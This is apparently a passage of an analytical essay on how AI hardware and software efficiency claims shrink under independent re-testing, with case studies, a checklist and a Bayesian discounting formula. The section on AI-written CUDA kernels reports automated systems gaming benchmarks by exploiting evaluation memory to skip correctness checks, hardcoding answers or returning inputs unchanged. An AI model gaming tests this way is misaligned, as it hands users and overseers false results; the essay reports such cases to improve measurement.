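SemiAnalysis then tested Blackwell itself and got a very different answer. Its InferenceX benchmark, formerly InferenceMAX, runs open models on close to 1,000 chips. Patel and colleagues compared Blackwell with a well-tuned H100 system on DeepSeek-R1, at several speeds per user:

| Tokens per second for each user | Comparison | Gain |
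| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | Blackwell over H100, tokens per dollar | 9.7x |
| 60 | Rack over eight-chip Blackwell server, per chip | Just under 3x |
| 75 | Rack over H100 | Up to 55x |
| 116 | Rack over H100, with 4-bit against 8-bit numbers | Up to 98x |
| 116 | Blackwell over H100, tokens per dollar | 65x |
| 130 | Rack over eight-chip Blackwell server, per chip | Almost none |

The huge ratios appear where the H100 is close to its limit. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and runs best when spread over many chips. The rack has fast links between all 72 chips, while older servers link only eight this way. At 116 tokens a second, an H100 system can serve very few users, so almost any other system will look many times better. At 130, the batches are so small that a single eight-chip server can handle them, and the rack's extra links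 stop helping.

Patel and colleagues now say that Nvidia promised too little. Their numbers exceed 30x at some speeds, but the typical company selling access to this model served it at around 35 tokens a second, where the 9.7x per dollar is a better guide than the 65x. That 9.7x is still far more than the 3.4x from MLPerf, which used a model that isn't a mixture of experts. Anyone who settled on 3x after reading the 2024 criticism would have underestimated Blackwell for the kind of model that DeepSeek was about to make popular.

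InferenceX isn't fully independent, because Nvidia and its rival AMD lent the chips and their engineers helped configure them. The benchmark also uses random text and doesn't let the system reuse work from earlier requests, so real services may do better.

### Early tests and later software

Headline numbers also come from chip specifications. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips can do 1.5x as much 4-bit arithmetic as the original Blackwell. In a later MLPerf round, Nvidia reported up to 45% more throughput on DeepSeek-R1, a retained share of 92%. Patel and colleagues measured only a 1.1x improvement with 4-bit numbers, a retained share of 24%. They suspect that the software for the new chip wasn't ready.

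Serving software improves quickly. In some settings, throughput per chip on a Blackwell server doubled between October 2025 and February 2026 with no change in hardware. The baseline improves too, though usually more slowly once a chip is mature. The H100 gained up to 1.5x on one MLPerf test in a year.

Optimizations can also interfere with each other. Patel and colleagues found that AMD's chips ran well with 4-bit numbers, or with prefill and decode on separate chips, but poorly when the team combined these with spreading the model over many chips. The leading AI companies use all three at once, so multiplying the separate gains would overstate the combined gain.

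Software sometimes beats new hardware. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, an engine that plans the whole decoding process in advance. SemiAnalysis verified speeds of up to 500 tokens a second per user on one Blackwell server, about 3x as fast as a Blackwell Ultra rack running ordinary engines. At the same cost per token, the speedup is up to 2x.

### Vera Rubin

Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, has produced another 30x. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a Nvidia post from August 2026, reports up to 30x the throughput per megawatt of a Blackwell Ultra rack, and 35x lower cost per token, on coding agents. Later measurements are smaller:

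- In October, the developers of vLLM (2026), writing with Nvidia and others, reported 7.8x the throughput per chip of the original Blackwell rack on an agent benchmark, with both systems giving users the same speed. On an MLPerf test of a model that handles images and text, the gain over Blackwell Ultra was up to 3.7x.
- In November, Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reported a gain of more than 10x in throughput per watt for agents, on a new MLPerf test. For training models, the gain was up to 2x.

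The retained share would be about 68% if the August and November figures measured the same thing, but they may not, since the tests differ and neither figure is an average. Nvidia also took part in all of these measurements.

According to vLLM, a Vera Rubin chip has 5x the 4-bit arithmetic of the original Blackwell, about 2.4x the memory speed and 1.7x the speed of links between chips. No combination of these makes a 30x gain typical at the same load. A gain that large probably requires a setting where the older rack is close to its limit, as the H100 was at 116 tokens a second. Agents may often create that setting because their long histories strain memory, so a forecaster should use a much larger factor when estimating capacity for agents than for training runs.

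### Attention in production

A company that serves a method to millions of users has checked that it works, though the company may not publish the size of the gain.

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, does the same calculation but moves less data between a chip's slow and fast memory. The original paper claimed a 15% speedup over a record training time for one model and a 3x speedup over a common implementation of another. Because the results are the same apart from rounding, companies don't have to weigh speed against quality. Meta's production system chooses between FlashAttention and similar routines according to the load, and Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used versions of it as a standard component in their tests. Once everyone has adopted a method, it becomes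 part of the baseline and new claims no longer mention it.

Sparse attention saves more by changing the calculation. DeepSeek's version uses a scoring step that takes little compute to pick out the earlier tokens that matter, then compares the new token only with those. When DeepSeek released this in its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, the company cut its prices from $0.56 to $0.28 per million input tokens and from $1.68 to $0.42 per million output tokens. It reported about the same benchmark scores as for the previous model.

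The price cut is good evidence that DeepSeek believed in the saving, since it would otherwise have been giving up revenue on every request. It is weaker evidence of the saving's size, because companies also cut prices to win customers or when their margins are high. Sparse attention saves a lot on long texts and little on short ones, so forecasters can't work out either saving from a single price for all requests.

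By contrast, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, returned to full attention with its M2 model in October 2025. Its earlier M1 model had relied mostly on linear attention, which keeps a compact running summary instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. The company explained that this design had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks but turned out to be weaker at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. The software for serving linear-attention models was also less mature, which reduced the saving in practice.

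MiniMax kept pursuing cheaper attention after its 2025 reversal. By October 2026, vLLM had tuned its software for MiniMax Sparse Attention, so MiniMax had apparently found a version it was willing to use. A forecaster who took the reversal as proof that cheaper attention doesn't work would have been wrong within a year, as would one who extrapolated from M1.

### Google's energy per prompt

Google has published energy figures for real traffic, which are rarer than benchmark results. In August 2025, it reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, and that this had fallen 33-fold in a year. The count included idle machines, ordinary processors and memory, and the data centres' cooling and power losses. Counting only the AI chips while they were working gave 0.10 watt-hours, which leaves out more than half the energy.

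Critics objected that Google gave the median instead of the mean and didn't disclose how long the prompts and answers were. As an invented example, suppose 60% of prompts use 0.2 watt-hours and 40%, which need long reasoning, use 2. The median is 0.2 but the mean is 0.92, and only the mean can be multiplied by the number of prompts to get total energy. Critics also complained that the water figure left out power stations' water use, and that the carbon figure was reduced to reflect Google's purchases of clean energy.

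Another problem with treating the 33x reduction as an efficiency claim is that it compares what a typical prompt used in two different years, and the models answering those prompts changed in between. The reduction therefore combines the effects of new models, better software, better chips and higher machine utilization. Forecasters should not attribute it to any one method or add another method's gain on top. It does show that large reductions reach real users, which benchmark results can't establish.

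### The most common outcome

The table sorts the main cases by whether a method failed in use, helped only under some conditions, or helped generally. The conditions can be batch size, speed per user or text length.

| Claim | Headline factor | Result elsewhere | Retained share | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAGLE, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73x, one request | 1.21x at 128 requests | 35% | Helped generally, less under load |
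| Wide draft trees | 1.85x, one request | Below 1x at 64 requests | Below 0% | Some conditions |
| EAGLE-3 for agents | Over 2.5x, one request | Below 1x above 32 requests | Below 0% | Some conditions |
| GPUs over CPUs | 100x | 2.5x on average | 20% | Helped generally, far less than claimed |
| Blackwell over H100 | 30x | 9.7x to 65x per dollar | 67% to 123% | Some conditions for the full gain |
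| Vera Rubin per watt | 30x | Over 10x | About 68% | Some conditions for the full gain |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | None | Price cuts of 2x to 4x | Unknown | Helped most on long texts |
| MiniMax's linear attention | None | Dropped for full attention in M2 | Unknown | Failed, in that version |
| FlashAttention | 1.15x to 3x | Wide adoption | Unknown | Helped generally |

The most common result is a gain that depends on conditions, and the least common is outright failure. The share of the claimed gain that survives deployment ranges from below zero to above 100%. Much of that spread comes from the conditions, so the average would be a poor discount to apply to the next claim.

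Nine cases are very little evidence, and they aren't a random sample. Three are versions of speculative decoding, which researchers kept testing under load because they expected it to struggle there. Vendors supplied the hardware or the numbers for two of the others. Failures are probably under-counted, because a company that tries a method and drops it rarely publishes its reasons the way MiniMax did.

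## Which features of a report predict overstatement

Since retained shares vary so widely, it would help to know in advance which reports tend to shrink.

Computer scientists have had opinions about this for decades. Bailey (1991), in *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results*, gave joke advice to researchers who wanted their parallel computers to look faster than conventional supercomputers. Bailey worked at NASA and took the tricks from recent papers and talks. Hager, in *Fooling the masses with performance results on parallel computers*, returned to the list years later, and others have adapted it to deep learning. Several of the tricks have close counterparts in AI:

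| Bailey's advice | A counterpart in AI |
| --- | --- |
| Compare your 32-bit results with other people's 64-bit results | Nvidia's 30x for Blackwell set 4-bit numbers against 8-bit ones |
| Present the speed of one inner routine as the speed of the whole program | A headline turned TurboQuant's 8x on attention scores into a gain in "performance" |
| Leave the code on the rival machine untuned | Optimizer papers gave AdamW a training recipe from 2020 |
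| Project results from a small machine to a full-sized one | A gain on a small model becomes a forecast for the largest ones |

Bailey didn't count how often people used these tricks or measure how much their numbers shrank afterwards. The best evidence on the shrinkage comes from re-tests that change one feature of a comparison and measure how the multiple changes. Audits of published papers, like the health studies, show how common a feature is but not how much it inflates the results. Several well-known warning signs are supported only by a plausible argument.

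### Weak baselines

The evidence is strongest for weak baselines, and much of it comes from physics. Engineers predict how air or water moves by solving equations on a grid of points, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answer faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that did this for fluids and compared its speed with a standard method. They require a fair comparison to follow two rules:

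- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Authors often break this rule by timing a network against the very accurate solver that produced its training data. On a coarser grid that solver would be less accurate too, but much faster.
- Compare with an efficient method. Standard solvers for the same equation can differ in speed by orders of magnitude.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles, 76 of which claimed to beat the standard method. In 60 of the 76 (79%), the comparison broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful, and the remaining 14 passed. When they were unsure about a baseline, they passed it. They also emailed every article's authors, received 15 replies, six of which expressed disagreement, and changed six verdicts in response.

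They also re-ran ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the network lost in seven. The most cited article in the review had reported a speedup of up to 1,000x, which fell to 7x against a well-chosen solver on a laptop, a retained share of 28%. A claimed 80x speedup fell to slightly below 1x, and a claimed 24x speedup became a 10x slowdown, a retained share of −72%. These cases may not be typical, since the pair mostly picked highly cited articles about simple problems.

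The 79% figure probably doesn't carry over directly to language models. McGreivy and Hakim blame weak baselines partly on machine-learning researchers' unfamiliarity with numerical methods, whereas AdamW is well known among people who train language models. But the optimizer re-tests showed that researchers can choose the right baseline and still tune it poorly.

Graph learning, which makes predictions about networks such as papers that cite each other, has a similar problem with accuracy. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of those analysed, at least one baseline scored significantly below a value already published for the same method in another paper. In 38.5% of cases, using the best published value would have closed at least half the distance between the baseline and the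 best known result. The rates were lower for a group of datasets with a public leaderboard, where authors can easily look up the right number.

A paper with ten baselines counts towards the 67.1% even if only one is low, and that one may not affect the headline claim. The extraction may also have merged results from incompatible tests. In *Big Claims, Small Margins*, Podstawski (2026) tuned low-compute baselines for three recent studies that combine language models with graphs. One of these baselines came within three percentage points of the best reported result, or beat it, on 15 of 24 tasks. The reported result was still significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks that allowed a statistical test. A low baseline is a reason to discount a reported gain, but many gains remain after the discount.

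### Faster but worse

Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, separate a weak baseline from a difference in quality. Topology optimization is the problem of deciding where to put material in a part, such as a bracket, so that it is as stiff as possible. For a neural network called OAT, they started from the published times and changed one thing at a time:

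| Comparison | Speedup | Share of the total loss, in logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published times | 134x | |
| The same code on one workstation | 78.6x | 15% |
| An efficient version of the classical code | 18.6x | 39% |
| The classical code, timed only until its design is as good as OAT's | 3.47x | 46% |

The last step reduced the claimed speedup the most. The classical program normally keeps improving its design long after it has matched the network's, and the original comparison included that extra time. Moving to a different machine mattered much less. Yang and Wang found the matching point after the runs, which favours the classical code, and their estimates of the final speedup range from 1.5x to 3.5x. Keeping 25% of the claimed speedup is still a real gain. Another network, HGTO, had a published advantage of up to 9.6x but took 2.0 to 6.5 times as long as the improved classical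 code to reach the same quality.

Yang and Wang also audited a random sample of articles, 28 of which made speed claims. Eight of the 28, or 29%, clearly compared designs of unequal quality, with a 95% interval of 13% to 49%. That interval covers only sampling error. Language models did the coding and often disagreed with each other, and Yang and Wang counted 11 failures when they reviewed the verdicts themselves. Their rules also passed any article that didn't name its classical solver, and 15 of the 28 gave too little detail to judge the solver's efficiency. Counting partial failures raises the total to 24. The 29% is therefore closer to a minimum, and it doesn't show that topology researchers are more careful than fluid researchers.

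A forecaster should also check for costs that come before the first use. Someone has to train the network, and in AI the same applies to a draft model for speculative decoding. McGreivy and Hakim's formula gives the number of uses N that repays the cost:

N = (cost of data + cost of training) / (t × (1 − 1/s))

A method that needs training first breaks even after C / (t(1 − 1/s)) uses, where C is the training time, t is the old method's time per use and s is the speedup. Suppose a draft model takes 1,000 chip-hours to train and gives a 1.25x speedup. It saves 0.2 chip-hours on each chip-hour the old method would have taken, so the company breaks even after 5,000 chip-hours of such work. A large AI company would get there quickly, but a small one might never. For OAT, Yang and Wang put the break-even point at no more than 5.3 million designs, which few engineering firms will ever need.

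### Suspiciously large numbers

In McGreivy and Hakim's review, no article that stated a speedup above 5x got a clear pass. The stated speedups that passed were 2x, 4.1x and 4x to 5x. This is unsurprising, because comparing against a weak baseline is an easy way to produce a large speedup.

The size of a claim can be a poor guide to whether it is overstated, though. Yang and Wang re-ran the public code for a network that estimates how well materials conduct heat, and its published advantage of at least 2,280x fell to 3.6x against a better solver. But a design generator's claimed advantage of about 10,000x held up in full against its authors' own classical code. Yang and Wang didn't test whether a different classical algorithm would have done better than that code.

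A chip's peak speed also limits some gains. If a chip already runs at 20% to 50% of its theoretical peak, new software that does the same arithmetic on it can gain at most 2x to 5x. A larger reported gain must come from doing less arithmetic, which may affect quality, from an unusually slow baseline, or from a broken test.

Chen (2026) reports examples of a slow baseline and a broken test in *AutoTuneBench*, a system for measuring how well AI agents speed up the software that serves language models. Chen's best version of one routine ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft but only 2.03 times as fast as the code the agent had started from, a retained share of 30%. The system flags any speedup above 10x for a person to check, which caught two routines that appeared to run 61,000 times as fast. They were supposed to replace negative numbers with zero or something close to it, but the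 test inputs were all positive, so the routines passed by returning their input unchanged.

Small gains can also shrink between machines of the same model. One configuration gave 1.174x on one machine and 1.0049x on another, so only 3% of the gain remained.

### When AI searches for the speedup

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that run individual operations on Nvidia chips. It claimed speedups of 10-100× (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Outsiders couldn't reproduce them, and by 24 February the company had admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

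Sakana AI's researchers later examined the benchmark itself in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran an improved system on 200 benchmark tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x. When they removed the flawed tasks (88 of the 200, by a count of their tables), the average fell to 1.49x, a retained share of 35% on a log scale.

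In one flawed task, the standard PyTorch code did a full matrix multiplication where scaling each row would have been enough. The new kernel gave the right answer and ran 51 times as fast, but its speedup came from the wasteful baseline. In another, the code had to turn a list of numbers into proportions that add up to one. The list contained a single number, so the proportion was always one, and the kernel wrote in the answer without calculating it. It ran 124 times as fast, which adds about 0.6x to a plain average over 200 tasks.

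Chen's paper on trustworthy measurement describes 3.13x as the claim that collapsed in the February incident, but Sakana AI announced a different figure that month. The fall from 3.13x to 1.49x comes from dropping tasks, not from correcting the results on the same tasks.

Other teams found faults in the same benchmark, KernelBench. *Kevin* (2025) reports that the test inputs were often so small that launching a kernel took up much of the measured time. The test also let a new kernel reuse the memory where the correct answer had just been stored, so a kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass. *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by the benchmark's makers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists kernels that do nothing as one of the common ways to game the test.

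An automated search tends to find such faults because it keeps whatever scores best. A human engineer who sees a 61,000x speedup suspects a bug, but a search program with no check for implausible results keeps it and builds on it. Ordinary measurement error causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a system tries 1,000 kernels that are all as fast as the baseline, and each timing has a random error of about 5%. The best kernel will typically look just under 1.2 times as fast, but if the authors time it again, the gain disappears on average. People who try many ideas and publish the best one have the same problem, so a report is more convincing if its authors retested the winner using measurements that weren't used to choose it.

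Later teams have cleaned up their comparisons. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its system with kernels from Sakana AI's public archive of about 30,000. For each task, it checked the archive's kernels from fastest to slowest and used the first that did not game the test.

### Results that authors leave out

Authors are much more likely to mention speed when their method beats the standard ones. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 articles that claimed to beat standard methods with 60 articles about a type of network known to be slower. Both groups reported accuracy, but 80% of the first group compared speed or the computation required in the abstract, against 8% of the second. Only 12% of the second group made such a comparison anywhere in the article.

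If a paper claims that its method saves memory but never gives a running time, the omission is therefore a warning sign that the method may well be slower. The sign is weaker than the size of the gap suggests, because an article had to compare speed somewhere to enter the winning group. Authors who care mostly about accuracy may also have no reason to mention speed.

Reporting bias also gives forecasters a selected set of claims. In a random sample of abstracts on related methods, 220 of the 232 that described results mentioned only positive ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. Twenty reported successes are much less impressive if another twenty attempts failed and nobody published them.

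### Warning signs with thinner evidence

An "up to" figure should be discounted because it is a maximum, which is at least as large as the average. All four claims that McGreivy and Hakim list with the words "up to" failed their rules, but this is weak evidence, because 79% of all the claims failed and four random ones would all fail about 39% of the time. Even an average can be far from typical. *CudaForge* (2025) reports a mean speedup of 1.68x for its AI-written kernels on KernelBench, but the median was 1.11x.

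Testing on small models makes a result more uncertain, but it doesn't indicate whether the reported gain is too high or too low, because optimizers' gains mostly shrank with scale while the transformer's gains grew.

**Comparisons before training ends.** A method that learns quickly at first may have no advantage by the end, as happened to SOAP in some longer runs. Nobody seems to have measured how often early comparisons inflate published claims. A report should show results at the end of training, with settings chosen for a run of that length.

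**Quality tested only on easy tasks.** Standard benchmarks can miss a loss of quality, as they did for MiniMax's linear attention. Yang and Wang describe a claim of about 3,900x for a network that sometimes designed parts in disconnected pieces. The network's average error excluded the 4% of designs with this problem. A forecaster can ask whether the tests include the hardest work users will do, and whether the average leaves out any failures.

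In Yang and Wang's audit, only a quarter of the articles linked to code, and none of the 28 speed claims came with a full description of how the methods were timed. But nobody has shown that claims without code shrink more when retested than claims with it. Missing code mostly means that nobody can check the claim, so it should widen a forecaster's range more than it lowers the estimate.

**Commercial interest.** Companies have a reason to exaggerate, but spin was no more common in press releases about commercially funded medical trials than in those about other trials, and Nvidia's 30x claim for Blackwell was too low in some settings. McGreivy and Hakim attribute the weak baselines they found mainly to academic incentives, since conferences and journals favour new ideas with positive results. A seller's involvement is a good reason to check the baseline more carefully, but not to discount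 a claim whose baseline is sound.

### Signs that a claim will hold up

An independent re-test is the best sign of whether a headline factor is overstated, provided its conditions are close to those in the forecast. Its result can then replace the headline factor entirely. But re-tests can also be wrong, and their mistakes often make a method look worse. In Chen's experiments, a default setting cut off 144 of 148 answers from a language model partway through, which made the model look unable to write working code. Another bug disabled, for a day, the feature Chen was trying to evaluate. A re-test that finds no gain is more convincing if the testers show that the method was running properly, for example by first reproducing one of the original numbers.

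Released code lets other people find mistakes, but it is little help to a forecaster until someone has run it. Podstawski read the code behind one study that concluded that text barely helps to classify papers in a common dataset, and found that it matched papers with the wrong labels. A simple text-based model got 29% right with the faulty labels and 81% with the correct ones, although Podstawski couldn't confirm that the published result came from that code. Other faults mattered less. Several papers chose settings by looking at the test results, but in a reconstruction of one such case this raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points on average.

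Adoption by a rival is strong evidence that a gain exists, because the rival has no reason to flatter the inventor and pays its own switching costs. It is weaker evidence of how large the gain is, as with Muon.

A lower price is better evidence the longer it lasts, because a company that sells below cost loses more with every request. But prices also fall without any particular new method. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 5x to 10x a year, which means it halves in roughly four to five months. A price cut therefore supports an efficiency claim only if it is clearly larger than competitors' cuts over the same period.

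### A checklist

The warning signs are ordered roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest. A sign is labeled "measured" if researchers have tested it or counted its effect somewhere, though often outside AI, and "judged" if it rests on reasoning or a few cases.

| Check | What to do with the estimate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The baseline is old, untuned or slower than the best available | Lower it, often by more than half in logarithms | Measured |
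| The new method's output is worse than the baseline's | Use the multiple at equal quality | Measured |
| The gain is for one component, or for a nearly idle chip | Convert it to the whole system under normal load | Measured |
| An automated search found the gain, and nobody re-timed the winner on a fresh test | Lower it, and look for faults in the test | Measured |
| Software alone gives more than about 10x | Look for a weak baseline or broken test before using it | Measured |
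| The report leaves out speed, cost or quality | Assume that the missing result is probably unfavourable | Measured |
| The headline says "up to" | Replace it with a median or an average over real work | Measured |
| The authors left out training or other one-off costs | Work out how many uses repay them | Judged |
| The comparison stops before training ends | Lower it | Judged |
| The quality tests are easy, or leave out failures | Lower it for difficult work | Judged |
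| The test models are much smaller than those in the forecast | Widen the range in both directions | Judged |
| No code is available | Widen the range | Judged |
| The seller made the measurement | Check the baseline again, but don't discount twice | Judged |
| Independent testers measured the gain under similar conditions | Use their number in place of the headline | Measured |
| Outsiders have run the released code without finding serious faults | Raise it a little | Judged |
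| A rival has adopted the method | Treat the gain as real, but not necessarily as large as claimed | Judged |
| The price fell faster than competitors' prices and stayed low | Raise it | Judged |

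## Calculating how far to update on a claim

Most checklist entries give a direction, such as "lower it" or "widen the range", but no amount. To get an amount, a forecaster has to combine the claim with how far reports of this kind usually miss and how large real gains usually are. The usual size of real gains matters even when a report is honest and careful.

### Why the most impressive claim is too high

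Suppose 100 teams each invent a method whose true gain is 1.1x, and each team measures its own method honestly. The measurements contain random error with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the truth) of 0.4 in logarithms, so a result is often too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The errors roughly cancel across the teams, but the result that gets into the news is the highest one, which will be about 3x on average.

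If the true gains also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around 1.1x, the highest claim is typically about 3.9x and the true gain behind it is about 1.7x. The top method is better than most, but luck accounts for more than half of its claimed gain in log terms.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It also affects companies bidding for a contract, since the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the version that affects anyone who compares estimates and picks the best, and called it the optimizer's curse. (This optimizer is a person making a choice, unrelated to training optimizers such as AdamW.)

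In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation error, raising the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart. At 3 apart, it is only 0.07. The curse is therefore worst in fields where the real gains are close together compared with the errors.

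Picking the option with the highest estimate can still be the right decision, but believing that estimate is a mistake, as Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse*.

Publication can add a second filter by favoring statistically significant results. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 for a study with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, but it climbs steeply once that chance falls below about 50%. The paper gives the example of a survey in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl first. Other research suggests that any real difference is well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant result from a survey of that size would on average be eight times the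 true difference.

Reporting only significant results can also exaggerate speedups. If a method is truly 2% faster and the standard error of the timing is 5%, the measured speedup has to reach about 9.8% to pass the usual test of significance. Any speedup that passes is therefore at least 4.9 times the true one.

The exaggeration ratio depends on the true effect, which nobody knows, so it works better as a warning than as a correction. *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025) quotes a passage in which Gelman describes the value of these calculations as fundamentally rhetorical. Correcting a particular claim requires an explicit guess about how large similar gains usually are.

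### The update on a log scale

That guess is called a prior. The calculation needs four inputs, all in natural logarithms. The values below are illustrative, not estimates from data.

- **m**, the typical true gain for this kind of method. Here m = ln 1.1 = 0.095.
- **t**, how much true gains vary. At t = 0.3, about two thirds of methods have a true gain between 0.8x and 1.5x.
- **b**, the bias, or how much reports overstate on average. At b = 0.25, a typical report is 1.28 times too high.
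- **s**, the random error in reports. At s = 0.4, a report is often off by a further factor of 1.5 in either direction.

If the true gains and the errors both follow bell curves (normal distributions), the best estimate of the true log gain is

estimate = m + t² / (t² + s²) × (claim − b − m)

The forecaster subtracts the bias from the claim, finds how far the result is above a typical gain, and adds only a fraction of that distance to the typical gain. The fraction is the share of the variation between claims that comes from real differences between methods, which here is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36.

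For a claim of 2x, whose logarithm is 0.693:

0.095 + 0.36 × (0.693 − 0.25 − 0.095) = 0.22, or about 1.25x

For a claim of 10x, whose logarithm is 2.303:

0.095 + 0.36 × (2.303 − 0.25 − 0.095) = 0.80, or about 2.2x

The fraction follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence. Dario Amodei worked it out for *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The result is an average of the prior and the claim, each weighted by one over its variance. The post compares this to BeerAdvocate, a website that in effect gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with five real five-star reviews then scores about 4.1. A headline claim is similar to a beer with few reviews, so the prior gets much of the weight.

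The estimate's standard deviation is the square root of t² × s² / (t² + s²), which is 0.24 here. For the 2x claim, there is an 80% chance that the true gain is between 0.92x and 1.7x, and an 18% chance that the method gives no gain or makes things worse.

The middle of that range is 1.25x, and the average multiple is about 1.28x. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to GiveWell, points out that averaging logarithms and then converting back understates the average value. A forecaster of costs, however, has to average the relative cost, which is one over the multiple, and that average corresponds to a gain of 1.21x. These differences hardly matter for a 2x claim, but they grow with the width of the range.

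A forecaster whose prior describes the whole pool of claims doesn't need to discount a claim further for being the largest in the pool, because the formula already corrects for that. If a team tries many variants and reports the fastest without timing it again, however, the extra luck comes from a search within a single report and belongs in b.

### Allowing for adoption

A forecast of what the industry will pay also depends on whether companies use the method. If there's a 40% chance that they will, the expected log gain is 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.088, which corresponds to a 1.09x gain.

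The 1.09x is an average of two possible outcomes, no gain and a gain of around 1.25x. It's useful for a forecast that adds up many methods, where successes and failures average out. For a single method, it's better to keep the two outcomes separate.

Multiplying by 40% also assumes that adoption doesn't depend on how well the method works, but companies usually test a method before adopting it. If they adopt only methods whose true gain exceeds 1.2x, and the overall chance of adoption is still 40%, the average gain among adopted methods is about 1.47x and the expected gain rises from 1.09x to 1.17x. So the simple calculation is probably too low when companies test carefully, and more accurate when they adopt whatever is popular.

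### What changes the answer

The table changes one input at a time and leaves out adoption.

| Inputs | Estimate for a 2x claim | Estimate for a 10x claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 1.25x | 2.2x |
| No bias (b = 0) | 1.36x | 2.4x |
| Double the bias (b = 0.5) | 1.14x | 2.0x |
| Half the error (s = 0.2), or true gains that vary twice as much (t = 0.6) | 1.40x | 4.3x |
| Double the error (s = 0.8), or true gains that vary half as much (t = 0.15) | 1.15x | 1.4x |
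| Typical true gain of 1x | 1.17x | 2.1x |
| Typical true gain of 1.3x | 1.39x | 2.5x |

For a 2x claim, the inputs matter about equally, and the estimate stays between 1.14x and 1.40x in every row. For a 10x claim, the ratio of t to s matters far more than any other input. A forecaster facing a huge claim should therefore spend most of their effort estimating how reliable the measurement is and how often methods of this kind turn out to be exceptional.

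Most items in the checklist change b or s:

- An old or untuned baseline raises b, unless someone has measured how much a better baseline would gain. In that case it's better to correct the claim itself.
- A search that nobody re-timed, or a report that leaves out speed or quality, raises b and probably s.
- Missing code, or test models much smaller than those in the forecast, raise s and leave b alone.
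- A gain for one component, an "up to" figure or a gain at lower quality calls for a conversion before the claim enters the formula at all.
- Adoption by a rival raises the probability of adoption. It also makes a gain below 1x unlikely.

Two teams each claim a 4x efficiency gain. The first tuned its baseline and released code that others have run, so a forecaster chooses b = 0.1 and s = 0.25. The second used an old baseline and released nothing, so the forecaster chooses b = 0.5 and s = 0.6. The discounted estimates are 2.2x for the first claim and 1.3x for the second. Differences in report quality can also reverse the ranking of two claims. With the same inputs, a 3x claim from the first team becomes 1.9x, and a 6x claim from the second becomes 1.4x.

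An independent re-test goes into the formula as a second measurement, with little or no bias and a smaller error. If testers find 1.3x with an error of 0.15 after the 2x claim, the combined estimate is 1.29x, with 72% of the weight on the re-test. The two results have to be independent, so a vendor's second test on the same favourable setup adds almost nothing.

The reply to GiveWell also warns against counting the same scepticism twice. If an analyst has already cut a 4x claim to 2x because such claims usually shrink, the 2x already includes the analyst's prior, and a forecaster who then applies the formula to it will end up too low.

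Ideally, the inputs would come from a record of past claims and re-tests, with b estimated as the average log gap between claim and re-test, and m as the average re-tested gain. In the seven optimizer comparisons, the average gap is about 0.4 if the limits in the table are treated as exact values. With b = 0.4, the estimate for a 2x claim falls from 1.25x to 1.18x. But seven comparisons, mostly from one benchmark, aren't enough to establish b.

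### Should a huge claim move a forecaster at all?

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote GiveWell's post, went further than shrinking large estimates. Often a rough estimate's error grows with its size. Someone who claims a charity does 1,000 times as much good as usual has typically multiplied more guesses together than someone who claims twice as much. Karnofsky sets the prior's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, and supposes that an estimate of X has an error of X. The formula then gives

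estimate = X / (X² + 1)

This is 0.5 when X is 1, 0.4 when X is 2 and about 0.1 when X is 10, so past a certain point a larger claim is weaker evidence of a large effect.

The result also applies to efficiency claims. In the starting example, the error for a 2x claim is 0.4. If the error grows in proportion to the log of the claim, it is about 1.33 for a 10x claim, and the estimate becomes 1.21x. The 10x claim therefore raises the estimate slightly less than the 2x claim does.

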